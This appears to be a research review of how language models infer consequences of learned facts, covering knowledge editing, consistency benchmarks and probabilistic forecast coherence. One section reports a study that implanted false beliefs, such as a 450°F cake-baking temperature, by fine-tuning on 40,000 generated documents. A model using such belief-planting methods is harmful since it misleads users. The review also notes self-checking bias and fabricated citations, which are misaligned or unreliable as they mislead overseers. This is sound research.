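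- *A hierarchy*: 110 categories of animals and objects, described in 2,200 short articles. The relations were real but the words were nonsense, so "gruds are abmes" meant that dogs are mammals.

The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers without showing it the options, so it couldn't work backwards from them.

When the facts about celebrities were in its prompt, the model reversed them almost perfectly. When it was fine-tuned on them instead, it scored close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it always chose names that had followed a description in training. The prompt's advantage was smaller for the comparisons, perhaps because nonsense words are hard to keep track of in a long prompt. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also lowered the scores.

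On the syllogisms, fine-tuning did better than chance, possibly through word association alone. A model trained on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" learns to connect X with Y and Y with Z, which makes "All X include Z" more probable. That conclusion is valid, but the same kind of association would also lead from "Some birds are pets" and "Some pets are dogs" to the invalid conclusion "Some birds are dogs". Gemini did much better with both premises in its prompt, where a model can take account of "all" and "some" when it answers. Scoring valid and invalid syllogisms separately would test this conjecture.

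Association may also explain why fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals in the hierarchy. A model that has read that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings has another way to arrive at "eagles are a type of bird". The prompt helped least with categories for which the texts stated only the parent category. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse on the hierarchy's syllogisms with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning, so the prompt's advantage depends on how well the model can use it.

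### Training on written-out consequences

Lampinen and colleagues' remedy is to let the model draw the inferences in context, where it is good at them, and then train on the results:

1. The model rewrites each sentence in other forms, including reversed ones. For example, "trillips are taller than zax" becomes "zax are shorter than trillips".
2. The model reads the whole collection along with one chosen document, and writes out everything that follows from that document.
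3. The researchers fine-tune the model on the original texts and the new ones together.

This raised the score on the celebrities to about the level reached by putting the facts in the prompt. On the hierarchy, it often worked better than putting the facts in the prompt, although the categories with a single stated fact remained hard. Training on each generated sentence separately helped, perhaps because when a document states a fact twice, the second statement is easy to predict and the model learns little from it.

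The extra computation comes before training, in the second step, when the model has to read the entire collection once for every document, or 2,200 times for the hierarchy. The method also works only if the related facts fit into one prompt and the model reasons correctly about them, since any mistake becomes training data. Someone must also anticipate which kinds of inference will matter. The example rewritings included reversals, which were also what the tests measured, so the fine-tuned model may have been recalling sentences it had written. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the model would work out the consequences of the next fact it learns.

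### Moving the Eiffel Tower

*Knowledge editing* changes a stored fact in a trained model, ideally without disturbing anything else. ROME, a well-known method, finds a layer where the model seems to store facts about a subject and adjusts that layer's weights so that the model gives a new answer about the subject. MEMIT does this across several layers and can change many facts at once. MEND trains a second network to turn an ordinary fine-tuning step into a more local change.

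Suppose someone edits a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. The model should then also place the tower in Italy and give the Tiber as the river in the tower's city. Its directions from Berlin to the tower should lead south across the Alps instead of west. It should still give the same height for the tower and the Seine as the river in Paris.

The edit alone entails none of this. "The tower is in Rome" entails "The tower is in Italy" only when combined with the fact that Rome is in Italy. A model could also restore consistency by placing Rome in France, but it would then have to place the Colosseum there too. Some questions have no settled answer, such as whether the tower still opened for the 1889 World's Fair in Paris. Philosophers have theories about which beliefs to give up in such cases, but benchmarks mostly test consequences that nobody would dispute.

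Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these consequences *ripple effects* in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six tests, and the table shows how each applies to the tower.

| Test | What the edited model should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Apply rules such as "what is in a city is in its country" | The tower is in Italy |
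| Compositionality I | Continue from the new answer to a further fact | The river of the tower's city is the Tiber |
| Compositionality II | Reach the new fact from another subject | Gustave Eiffel's most famous tower is in Rome |
| Subject aliasing | Apply the edit under another name | The "Iron Lady" is in Rome |
| Preservation | Keep the other answers when there can be several | None, since the tower has only one city |
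| Relation specificity | Leave independent facts alone | The height is unchanged |

The route from Berlin falls outside the benchmark, which covers only facts within two steps of the edit.

Cohen and colleagues used 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. They counted only successful edits and test questions that the model could handle before the edit. ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy across the models. These averages overstate how well the methods did on the other tests because they include subject aliasing, where accuracy never fell below 86.8%. On GPT-2, the three methods scored 27 to 39% on logical generalization and 14 to 39% on the two compositionality tests. The edits also damaged facts that should have stayed the same, on which the methods scored only 34 to 39%.

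Only some of these failures are contradictions. In samples of 200 failures after ROME edits, the models gave the old answer in 20.5 to 27% of cases, as when a model says the tower is in both Rome and France. In another 31 to 45%, they gave an answer such as "unknown", which misses the inference but doesn't contradict the new fact. The rest were other wrong answers or unrelated text.

Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than changing the weights. It scored 29 points higher than ROME, a weight-editing method, on Llama and more than 10 points higher on GPT-NeoX. With the fact in the prompt, GPT-3 averaged 78 to 90%, but only 31 to 69% on logical generalization, where it often declined to answer.

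### Longer chains

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested edits with questions that require combining two to four facts. One asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator is headquartered. Before any edit, the answer is Emeryville, where Pixar is based. If the edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing, the correct answer becomes Beijing.

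The table gives percentages for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Each multi-hop question had three wordings and counted as correct if the model answered any of them correctly. The "real" columns use changes that happened between 2021 and 2023, such as a new prime minister.

| Method | Invented edits recalled | Multi-hop | With chain of thought | Real edits recalled | Multi-hop | With chain of thought |
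|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 40.5 | 39.5 | – | 34.3 | 46.8 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 | 99.0 | 16.0 | 38.2 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 | 100 | 0.3 | 11.3 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 100 | 0.3 | 4.8 |

GPT-J scored only 40.5% on combining facts before any edit, so MEMIT's 7.0% should be compared with that score rather than with 100%. The loss is still more than four-fifths.

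Zhong and colleagues' alternative, MeLLo, leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores the edits as a searchable list of sentences. The model splits a question into parts, answers each one, looks up the most similar edit, and changes its answer if the edit contradicts it. With GPT-J, accuracy on the invented edits was 38.9%, but it fell to 14.2% when the list held the edits for all 3,000 questions. MeLLo puts the relevant fact into the prompt, so its success is further evidence for the advantage of giving facts in context.

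### Editing newer models

Weight edits still have this problem in more capable models. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, edited Qwen3-32B with realistic changes, such as a fictional person becoming the head of a real company. The table gives percentages for answers produced without a chain of thought. AlphaEdit is a newer method related to MEMIT.

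| Method | Reworded question about the fact | Multi-hop question | Question needing two or three new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.7 | 3.0 | 13.5 |
| MEMIT | 61.7 | 3.6 | 15.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 4.3 | 15.6 |
| Fine-tuning on reworded questions | 100 | 86.5 | 36.5 |
| Training on self-written multi-hop questions | 99.4 | 93.8 | 71.9 |

In the last method, the model answers its own questions with a background story in the prompt. Gao and colleagues then train it to give the same answers without the story. Like Lampinen and colleagues' remedy, this turns inferences made in context into training data.

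The 86.5% for ordinary fine-tuning is much higher than the roughly 30% that Shi found when the new fact came first, probably because Gao and colleagues' questions put it last, where the model only has to repeat the new answer. The model knows nothing else about a fictional executive, so a question that needs only one new fact can hardly continue from that person to another fact. When a question needed two or three new facts, accuracy fell to 36.5%. MQuAKE has the same weakness, since 241 of 300 two-hop cases in Shi's sample for one Qwen model ended in the new fact. A good overall score may therefore be weak evidence that the model has learned what follows from a new fact.

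Shi's own remedy, LEGIBLE, changes the model's internal representations. For example, if the new fact is that a person is a citizen of Japan, LEGIBLE trains the model to represent "the country of citizenship of" that person as the original model represents "Japan" in a neutral sentence. When the new fact came first, accuracy rose to between 62% and 71% in three models, which was higher than their accuracy with their original facts.

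Even so, the edits also damaged other facts that the models had known. Shi tested known facts about the same relation for other subjects, such as other people's citizenship. The models got 26 to 42% of these right after ordinary fine-tuning and 46 to 66% after LEGIBLE. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) calls such damage a negative ripple effect and treats it as a separate problem from failing to learn what follows from an edit.

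Putting a fact in the prompt does not guarantee good multi-step reasoning either. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that, with both kinds of editing, models answered multi-hop questions much less accurately than they recalled the edited fact, and the gap was larger in smaller models. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) tries to close this gap by finding the parts of the model that carry out multi-hop recall and adapting only those.

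### Forty thousand documents about cake

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested consequences much further from the original fact. They taught Llama 3.3 70B 24 false facts, one at a time. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, they described a world in which it is true and had another model write 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles and textbook passages. They then fine-tuned Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

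They compared this with a persuasive prompt and with AlphaEdit, using three tests that never stated the false fact. In the cake example, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, classified each response as consistent with the false fact or the true one, and the researchers excluded ambiguous responses.

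Both the prompt and the documents led the model to apply the false facts in all three tests, though less often in practical tasks when the fact was absurd. AlphaEdit mostly failed to do this, but the comparison puts it at a disadvantage because the researchers had to break each description into single-sentence edits.

The variety of the documents mattered more than repetition. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the same description. Variety made little difference on direct questions about the fact but greatly improved results on the indirect tests. This fits the finding that fine-tuning on reworded statements teaches a model to repeat a fact but often not to use it.

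The table compares the methods. The tests and models differ, so it shows only rough differences.

| Method | Consequences one or two steps away | Distant consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Fact in the prompt | Near-perfect reversals of plausible facts; 78–90% on RippleEdits with GPT-3 | Usually applied |
| Weight editing | 3–4% on Gao and colleagues' multi-hop questions | Rarely applied |
| Fine-tuning on reworded statements | Reversals near zero; about 30% when the new fact comes first | Applied much less than with varied documents |
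| Fine-tuning on written-out inferences | Reversals close to the level of the prompt; 94% on Gao and colleagues' multi-hop questions | – |
| Many varied documents | – | Usually applied, except for some absurd facts |

The good results for varied documents may not all come from inference. The documents were based on a description that included possible implications of the false fact, so some may have said outright that bakeries need better protection from heat. They are less likely to have stated the most remote consequences. For example, a model trained on a false law of gravity changed its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. A stricter test would remove every document that mentions a tested consequence before training.

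When a second model argued against the false fact over four turns, the model given the fact in its prompt often gave it up, while the model trained on documents usually defended it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that extra training made prompted facts more resistant to challenge, but still less resistant than facts implanted with documents. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, had almost no effect on implanted facts in Qwen3-32B.

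Yet a model can apply an implanted fact widely without losing the old one. The model trained on the false law, under which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, used that law to solve physics problems. When the researchers asked the same model to criticise a text stating it, the model correctly identified the law as false.

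## Do models accept what follows from their own answers?

An edited model that places the Eiffel Tower in both Rome and France contradicts itself about a fact that an experimenter changed. Researchers can also test for contradictions about facts that nobody has changed. They ask the model whether P is true and whether P implies Q, then ask about Q in a separate conversation and check whether the model's answer is consistent with its first two.

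A model contradicts itself if it accepts the statements "Birds have wings" and "A blackbird is a bird" but denies "Blackbirds have wings".

The third question must be asked in a separate conversation so that the first two answers are not in context. The first statement also has to hold without exceptions, since a model can accept "Birds can fly" as a generalisation and correctly deny that penguins can fly.

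### Birds and blackbirds

In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran this test on 14 models using Leap-of-Thought, an existing collection of such triples. A typical prompt asked whether the statement "A sandpiper has a wing" was true and allowed only 1 (yes) or 0 (no) as a reply. They threw out 593 of the 1,289 triples as flawed, including one in which a flower was labelled as never being a plant. In the remaining 696, the property is either always true of both the group and its member or never true of either, which should exclude cases like the penguin.

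The coherence score is the share of conclusions that a model accepts after accepting both premises, or one minus the conditional violation rate. It ranged from 72.6% for Claude 2.0 to 88.6% for Claude Instant 1.2, so even the highest-scoring model denied more than a tenth of the conclusions that its own answers entailed.

The table gives percentages for six of the models. "Match" is how often a model gave the same answer about the group and the member, counting only triples where it answered that the member belongs to the group. The last column shows how often the answers would match if errors were independent and occurred at the rate implied by the model's overall accuracy.

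| Model | Accuracy | Coherence | Match | Expected match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.0 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4 | 89.9 | 84.7 | 89.5 | 81.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.6 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 79.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 86.4 | 73.7 | 83.3 | 76.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.5 | 75.3 | 87.9 | 67.4 |
| Claude 2.0 | 71.0 | 72.6 | 82.7 | 58.8 |

All six models matched more often than independent errors would predict. Their answers about blackbirds may depend on what they have stored about birds, but there are other possible explanations. Some properties may be hard to judge for any animal. The expected match rates may also be too low, because they are calculated from overall accuracy, which includes the questions about membership. A model that often denied that a sandpiper is a bird would have lower overall accuracy, but the match rate excludes those triples.

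Most of the mismatches are contradictions, in which the model attributed a property to the group but denied it to the member. GPT-4's published percentages imply that it did this in about 7% of triples and did the reverse, which is not a contradiction, in about 3%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures are about 11% and 1%. The models may be less confident about particular animals because training text contains less about a sandpiper's wings than about birds' wings in general.

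Bigger models were not reliably more coherent, since Claude Instant 1.2 scored higher than the larger and newer Claude 3 Opus. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Ward and colleagues don't say whether they asked the three questions in separate conversations. If they asked them in the same conversation, the scores overstate the models' coherence.

### Judging a medical trial

Many real inferences have more than two premises. Reviewers who summarise medical research, for example, have to judge how far they can trust each trial. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes such reviews, has a procedure for this called RoB 2, short for "risk of bias". The reviewer answers 22 sub-questions in five areas, or domains:

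1. how the trial assigned participants to treatments;
2. whether participants or staff departed from the assigned treatment;
3. missing data;
4. how the trial measured its outcome;
5. whether the report selected its results.

Published rules turn the answers in each domain into a judgement of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk". The overall judgement is generally the worst of the five domain judgements.

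*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LogiMed-RoB, a benchmark built from these rules. Ten models carried out 626 assessments of 201 trials. In each domain, the model answered the sub-questions and gave its own judgement. The researchers then applied the rules to the model's answers and compared the result with its judgement.

Suppose many patients left a schizophrenia trial because of their symptoms. The correct answers to the sub-questions are that data are missing, that nothing shows the result to be unaffected, and that whether a patient's data are missing probably depends on how the patient was doing. Under the rules, these answers give "high risk". A model can wrongly reach "low risk" in two ways. It may say that the trial has data for nearly everyone, which is false but gives "low risk" under the rules, so the model is wrong but consistent.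 Or it may answer every sub-question correctly and then fail to apply the rules.

The table gives the results for two of the models as percentages. The last two rows compare the domain judgements with those of the human experts who originally assessed the trials.

| | GPT 5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Domain judgement follows from the model's sub-answers | 78.7 | 79.2 |
| The same, for departures from treatment only | 48.2 | 55.3 |
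| All five domain judgements follow | 28.1 | 31.7 |
| Overall judgement follows from the five domain judgements | 96.2 | 100 |
| Model's own domain judgement agrees with the experts | 55.4 | 61.2 |
| Rule-derived domain judgement agrees with the experts | 55.5 | 66.2 |

The models mainly had difficulty deriving domain judgements from their sub-answers. In the examples that Huang and colleagues print, the model gives both in the same reply, so it departed from the rules even with its own sub-answers in context.

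The blackbird test checks that the model accepts the link between premise and conclusion, whereas LogiMed-RoB takes the link from Cochrane. A mismatch on LogiMed-RoB is therefore not necessarily a contradiction, because the model may not know one of Cochrane's rules or may weigh the sub-answers differently than Cochrane does.

The overall judgement is a much easier test, because the prompt lists the five domain judgements and the model mostly has to pick the worst. Some of GPT 5.1's few failures may be defensible. In one printed example, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged a trial "high risk" overall after finding "some concerns" in four domains and "low risk" in the fifth. The benchmark counts this as an error, but under RoB 2, as the paper describes it, the overall judgement can be more severe when there are concerns in several domains.

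Huang and colleagues describe a "catastrophic Error Compounding Effect", in which small failures accumulate along the chain. Most of this effect can be explained by multiplying the rates at which the judgement in each domain follows from the sub-answers. If mismatches in the five domains were independent, all five judgements would follow in about 26% of GPT 5.1's assessments and 29% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, slightly below the observed figures.

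### Right for the wrong reasons?

Huang and colleagues report that when a model's own judgement differed from the rule-derived one, the model's own judgement usually agreed with the experts. They count 974 cases where GPT 5.1's own judgement was right and 245 where the rule-derived one was, compared with 721 and 319 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They conclude that these models often get the right answer for the wrong reasons.

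These counts are inconsistent with the paper's other figures. GPT 5.1's two counts add up to 1,219 mismatches, but a match rate of 78.7% over 3,129 judgements implies only about 670. Claude Sonnet 4.5's add up to 1,040, but its match rate implies about 640. The split between the two kinds of mismatch is also doubtful. Claude's rule-derived judgements agreed with the experts more often than its own judgements did, which is impossible if its own judgement was usually right when the two differed. GPT 5.1's two accuracies are almost equal, so its two kinds of mismatch should be about equally common.

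For departures from treatment, however, Claude's results are consistent with each other. The rule-derived judgement was right and Claude's own was wrong in 163 cases, while the reverse was true in 95. The rule-derived judgements were also more accurate (66% against 52%), so Claude would have done better in this domain to follow its own sub-answers.

The accuracy figures also help separate wrong sub-answers from failures to apply the rules. Replacing each of GPT 5.1's judgements with the one its sub-answers imply would remove every mismatch but leave accuracy at about 55%. If the experts followed the rules, the remaining errors must come from sub-answers that differ from theirs. Failure to apply the rules matters more for some weaker models. The same replacement would raise Qwen3 32B's accuracy from 35% to 58%.

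### Checking an answer is also an inference

A model that answers "15" to "What is 7 + 8?" should also accept that 15 is correct. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) opens with an example in which ChatGPT did not. In September 2023, it answered "15" but replied "False" when asked whether "7+8=15" was true or false. The paper calls the request for an answer the generator query and the request to check it the validator query. *Generator-validator consistency* is the share of cases in which the two responses agree.

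A model that approves everything would score 100% on the simplest version of this test. Li and colleagues prevent this in two ways, and guessing scores 50% in both. In some tasks, they ask the model for both correct and deliberately incorrect answers, and the checker has to approve the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. In others, the checker has to choose between the model's answer and an alternative, shown in random order. For example, the model gives one correct and one misleading answer to "What is Bruce Willis' real first name?", and then has to say which of "Walter" and "John" is right.

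The table shows consistency in June 2023, in percentages. Alpaca-30B was an open model.

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions | 95.3 | 89.6 | 79.9 |
| Rewriting a sentence in a given style | 94.3 | 92.6 | 74.6 |
| Addition and subtraction | 75.6 | 67.7 | 53.9 |
| Changing one number to make an equation true | 62.0 | 66.0 | 50.2 |
| Writing in character when the task conflicts with the character's beliefs | 52.0 | 79.6 | 49.0 |
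| Giving a harmless reply to a harmful question | – | – | 51.6 |
| Average | 75.8 | 79.1 | 59.9 |

A low score can come from either side. Suppose the model produces the kind of answer requested with probability g, and the checker judges answers correctly with probability v. If their errors are independent, then:

consistency = gv + (1 − g)(1 − v)

If 80% of the model's attempts succeed and the checker is perfect, consistency is 80%, and every inconsistency is a failed attempt that the checker correctly rejected. If the checker is right only 90% of the time, consistency falls to 74%. GPT-4's 75.6% consistency on arithmetic could therefore reflect errors in calculation, errors in checking, or both.

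### Ten newer models

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* applies the same idea to ten newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The study ran 3,951 trials on 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule and myocardial infarction. In each trial, a model was asked to produce something that met a stated condition, then asked in a separate call whether the result met it. Because some tests are easier to pass by guessing than others, the study corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does, with a score of 1 for perfect agreement.

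On a yes/no test, 75% agreement gives a score of 0.5, guessing gives 0, and doing worse than guessing gives a negative score. The table shows some of the results.

| What the model had to produce | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Mistral Large | All ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A valid example of a concept | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| An invalid example | 0.74 | 0.69 | −0.44 | 0.67 |
| A list of true attributes | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
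| A list of wrong attributes | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| A list of true examples | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

In one failure, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the six-yard line at a soccer stadium as an example and listed attributes such as being clearly marked and strategically important. In a second call, it answered that the line did not have all of those attributes.

Mistral Large usually accepted the examples it had given as valid, but it also accepted the ones it had given as invalid more often than guessing would. A tendency to approve whatever it is shown would explain both results, but not its good score on wrong attributes. According to the study, a better method is needed to separate this tendency from consistency. The individual scores are also noisy because each model had only about 33 trials per test on average.

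In other tests, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then solve the new version. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13. These scores are hard to interpret, because a model may have left the right answer among the options by mistake. If it then chose that answer, it solved the question correctly, but the test would count it as inconsistent.

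Randomness explains some of the disagreement. When the researchers ran 200 of the trials five times each, an average of 92.3% of the runs matched the trial's most common result.

Mancoridis and others (2025) studied models that define a concept correctly and then misapply it. A model that defines a square correctly and then denies that a certain figure is a square contradicts itself only if it also accepts that the figure has four equal sides and four right angles. Otherwise it may have misjudged the figure's sides or angles and applied the definition correctly to what it believed. To tell these cases apart, a test has to include questions about the sides and angles too.

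### When disagreement is useful

People check their work in order to find mistakes, so a checker that never disagrees with the first answer is useless. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Consistent, and both are right | Inconsistent, and the checker is wrong |
| Answer is wrong | Consistent, and both are wrong | Inconsistent, and the checker is right |

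A consistency score counts both outcomes on the right as failures. ChatGPT was wrong to reject "7+8=15", but if its first answer had been 16, a user would have wanted it to reject that answer.

Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 hard questions right. If it approves all its answers, it is perfectly consistent, and 20% of the answers it approves are right. If it instead approves 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, it approves 18 right answers and 24 wrong ones. Its consistency falls to 42%, but the share of approved answers that are right rises to 43%.

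Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, wanted to use models to screen answers to unsolved questions. They first tested this on 500 very hard questions with known answers. OpenAI's o3 answered about 20% correctly, but was right about 65% of the time when it judged other models' answers. They take this as evidence that checking is easier than answering.

That comparison is misleading, because most of the answers were wrong and a checker could score well by rejecting everything. The paper's detailed results cover 500 answers from five models, and its percentages imply that 65 were right. A checker that rejected all 500 would have been 87% accurate, better than any checker in those results.

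Counting how many right and wrong answers a checker approves is more informative. With a simple prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet approved about 445 of the 500 answers, including 59 of the 65 right ones. In the method whose approvals were most often right, two models checked each answer in three stages and approved it only if both agreed throughout. They approved 40 answers, of which 16 (40%) were right, compared with 13% of the original 500. But they also rejected three-quarters of the right answers.

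Models are particularly poor at rejecting their own mistakes. When Nie and colleagues used a simple prompt to have models check answers, the models overrated their own answers and those from other models by the same developer. Gemini strongly favored its own answers, while Claude overrated answers from every model. Having o3 check answers in three stages largely removed the bias.

Even a strict checker approves many wrong answers when the questions are hard enough. When the paper appeared, people had reviewed 91 of the answers to unsolved questions that passed the three-stage check, and judged only 10 correct. Many of the others cited references that don't exist.

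When a model checks its own answer, it may miss an error for the same reason it made the error. This could explain the link between consistency and medical mistakes in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*. The link became much weaker when the researchers left out one test, in which a model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then has to judge it. A common mistake in the medical cases was similar. Models gave broadly sound advice about how urgently a patient needed care but left out the warning signs. A model that doesn't think of the warning signs when it writes the advice is unlikely to notice they are missing when it checks.

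The evidence for this is weak, because the link appears only in a comparison across ten models. Within a single model, greater consistency on a medical concept did not predict more mistakes about it.

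## Do a model's probabilities fit together?

A model can give consistent yes/no answers and still contradict itself when it gives probabilities. Suppose it puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% and, in a separate chat, the chance of a dry day at 50%. As yes/no answers, these could become "yes" to rain and "no" to a dry day, which are consistent. But the probabilities add up to 120% instead of 100%.

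Yes/no tests can also find contradictions where there are none. Someone who is 90% sure of each of ten independent claims should be only about 35% sure that all ten are true. If "yes" means "probably", that person should answer yes to each claim and no when asked whether all ten are true.

Probabilities therefore need their own test, based on rules such as these:

- The probabilities of P and not-P add up to 1.
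- "P and Q" is never more probable than P, or than Q.
- The probability of "P and Q" is the probability of P times the probability of Q given P. If the chance of rain is 70%, and rain gives a match a 50% chance of cancellation, the chance of both is 35%.

People often break these rules. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that language models break them in similar, systematic ways.

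### Finding mistakes without knowing the answers

Nobody can check a forecast about 2035 against the outcome yet, but if a model gives 70% to an event and 50% to its negation, at least one of those numbers must be wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that looking for contradictions like this can expose mistakes where people can't judge a model's answers, either because nobody knows the truth or because the model is better at the task than they are. Programmers already tested software in a similar way, by running a program on related inputs and checking that the outputs were related as they should be.

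Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than people, scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If there are no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. In 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, Leela's scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25, so at least one of the scores must be wrong, even if no human player could tell which.

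When GPT-4 forecast both an event and its negation, the sum of the two probabilities was more than 20 points away from 100% in 10.9% of pairs. It failed 58.8% of the tests of Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). Fluri and colleagues take this as a sign that complex checks may still expose mistakes as models improve. But they score the Bayes tests by the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of just over 4 points counts as a failure, and the two failure rates are not comparable.

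In the legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo made bail decisions about 1,560 suspects, then decided again after the researchers made each suspect's criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail to a suspect but approved it when the suspect's record was worse. These decisions violate a principle about how bail should work, not a law of logic.

### What a trader could be sure to gain

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measure violations of different rules on a single scale by treating a model's probabilities as prices in a betting market. If the prices are inconsistent, a trader can make a profit whatever happens. The *arbitrage* measure is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

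A trader who moves the price of an event from a to b gains log(b/a) if it happens and log((1 − b)/(1 − a)) if it doesn't, using natural logarithms. If F(P) is the model's probability for P and F(¬P) is its probability for not-P, the guaranteed profit is:

V = −2 log(√(F(P)(1 − F(¬P))) + √((1 − F(P))F(¬P)))

For the rain forecasts, F(P) is 0.7 and F(¬P) is 0.5. The two square roots are √0.35 ≈ 0.592 and √0.15 ≈ 0.387. They add up to about 0.9789, so V is about 0.043. To make this profit, the trader moves the price of rain to 0.592/0.9789, or about 0.60, and the price of a dry day to about 0.40.

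| Trade | Gain if it rains | Gain if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, from 0.70 to 0.60 | −0.147 | +0.277 |
| Dry day, from 0.50 to 0.40 | +0.190 | −0.234 |
| Total | +0.043 | +0.043 |

The new prices are also a corrected, consistent pair of forecasts. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is at least 0.01, which is roughly the profit from forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its negation. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but the profit is 0.057, because calling an 11% chance 1% is a bigger mistake than calling a 60% chance 50%.

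### Ten checks

Paleka and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and ran some of them both with and without a chain of thought. They took questions from forecasting websites and generated others from news articles, using only events that happened after the models' training data ended. A language model then wrote related questions, such as negations and combinations, and the tested models answered each one separately.

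The table gives failure rates for o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and the correlation across forecasters between arbitrage and the *Brier score*. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Each cell gives the figure for website questions, then for news questions.

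| Check | Rule | o1-mini failures (%) | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 1 | 58, 52 | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Equivalent questions get the same probability | 56, 53 | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P entails Q, P is no likelier than Q | 27, 18 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| And | "P and Q" is no likelier than either, and at least P + Q − 1 | 24, 23 | 0.68, 0.54 |
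| Or | "P or Q" is at least as likely as either, and at most P + Q | 48, 48 | 0.14, −0.24 |
| And–or | P + Q = "P or Q" + "P and Q" | 65, 57 | 0.20, 0.02 |
| But | "P or Q" = P + "Q but not P" | 60, 63 | 0.20, 0.63 |
| Conditional | P × "Q given P" = "P and Q" | 41, 66 | 0.92, 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same for three events | 30, 54 | 0.78, 0.75 |
| Evidence | P is the average of "P given Q" and "P given not-Q", weighted by the chance of Q | 47, 45 | 0.20, −0.11 |

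Paleka and colleagues did not measure how much each model's forecasts vary when it answers the same question repeatedly, so some of the failures may be random variation. Fluri and colleagues measured this variation in their paraphrase test and found that it accounted for less than a fifth of the large violations.

The researchers combined each forecaster's results on all ten checks into a single arbitrage score, which had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.62 for the website questions and 0.49 for the news questions. The models' error rates on a general knowledge test had correlations with the Brier score of 0.55 and 0.38, so consistency predicted accuracy only slightly better than general ability did. There were at most 15 forecasters, several of them versions of the same model, so a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be due to chance.

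### Always saying 50%

A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation check perfectly without knowing anything about the questions. The same forecaster passes seven of the ten checks, failing only the "but" check and the two conditional ones. For example, if P has a 50% chance and Q has a 50% chance given P, then "P and Q" should have a 25% chance, not 50%.

On the news questions, the three checks that this forecaster fails are the three that correlate best with accuracy. This makes sense, because a model can't pass them just by staying close to 50%.

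On the conditional check, the same forecaster would give the trader a profit of 0.069 each time. GPT-4o mini's average on the news questions was 0.062, and o1-mini's was about 0.07, so neither model did much better than a forecaster who knows nothing. A few extreme forecasts could have raised those averages, but both models also failed the check on most questions.

### Correcting one check and testing the others

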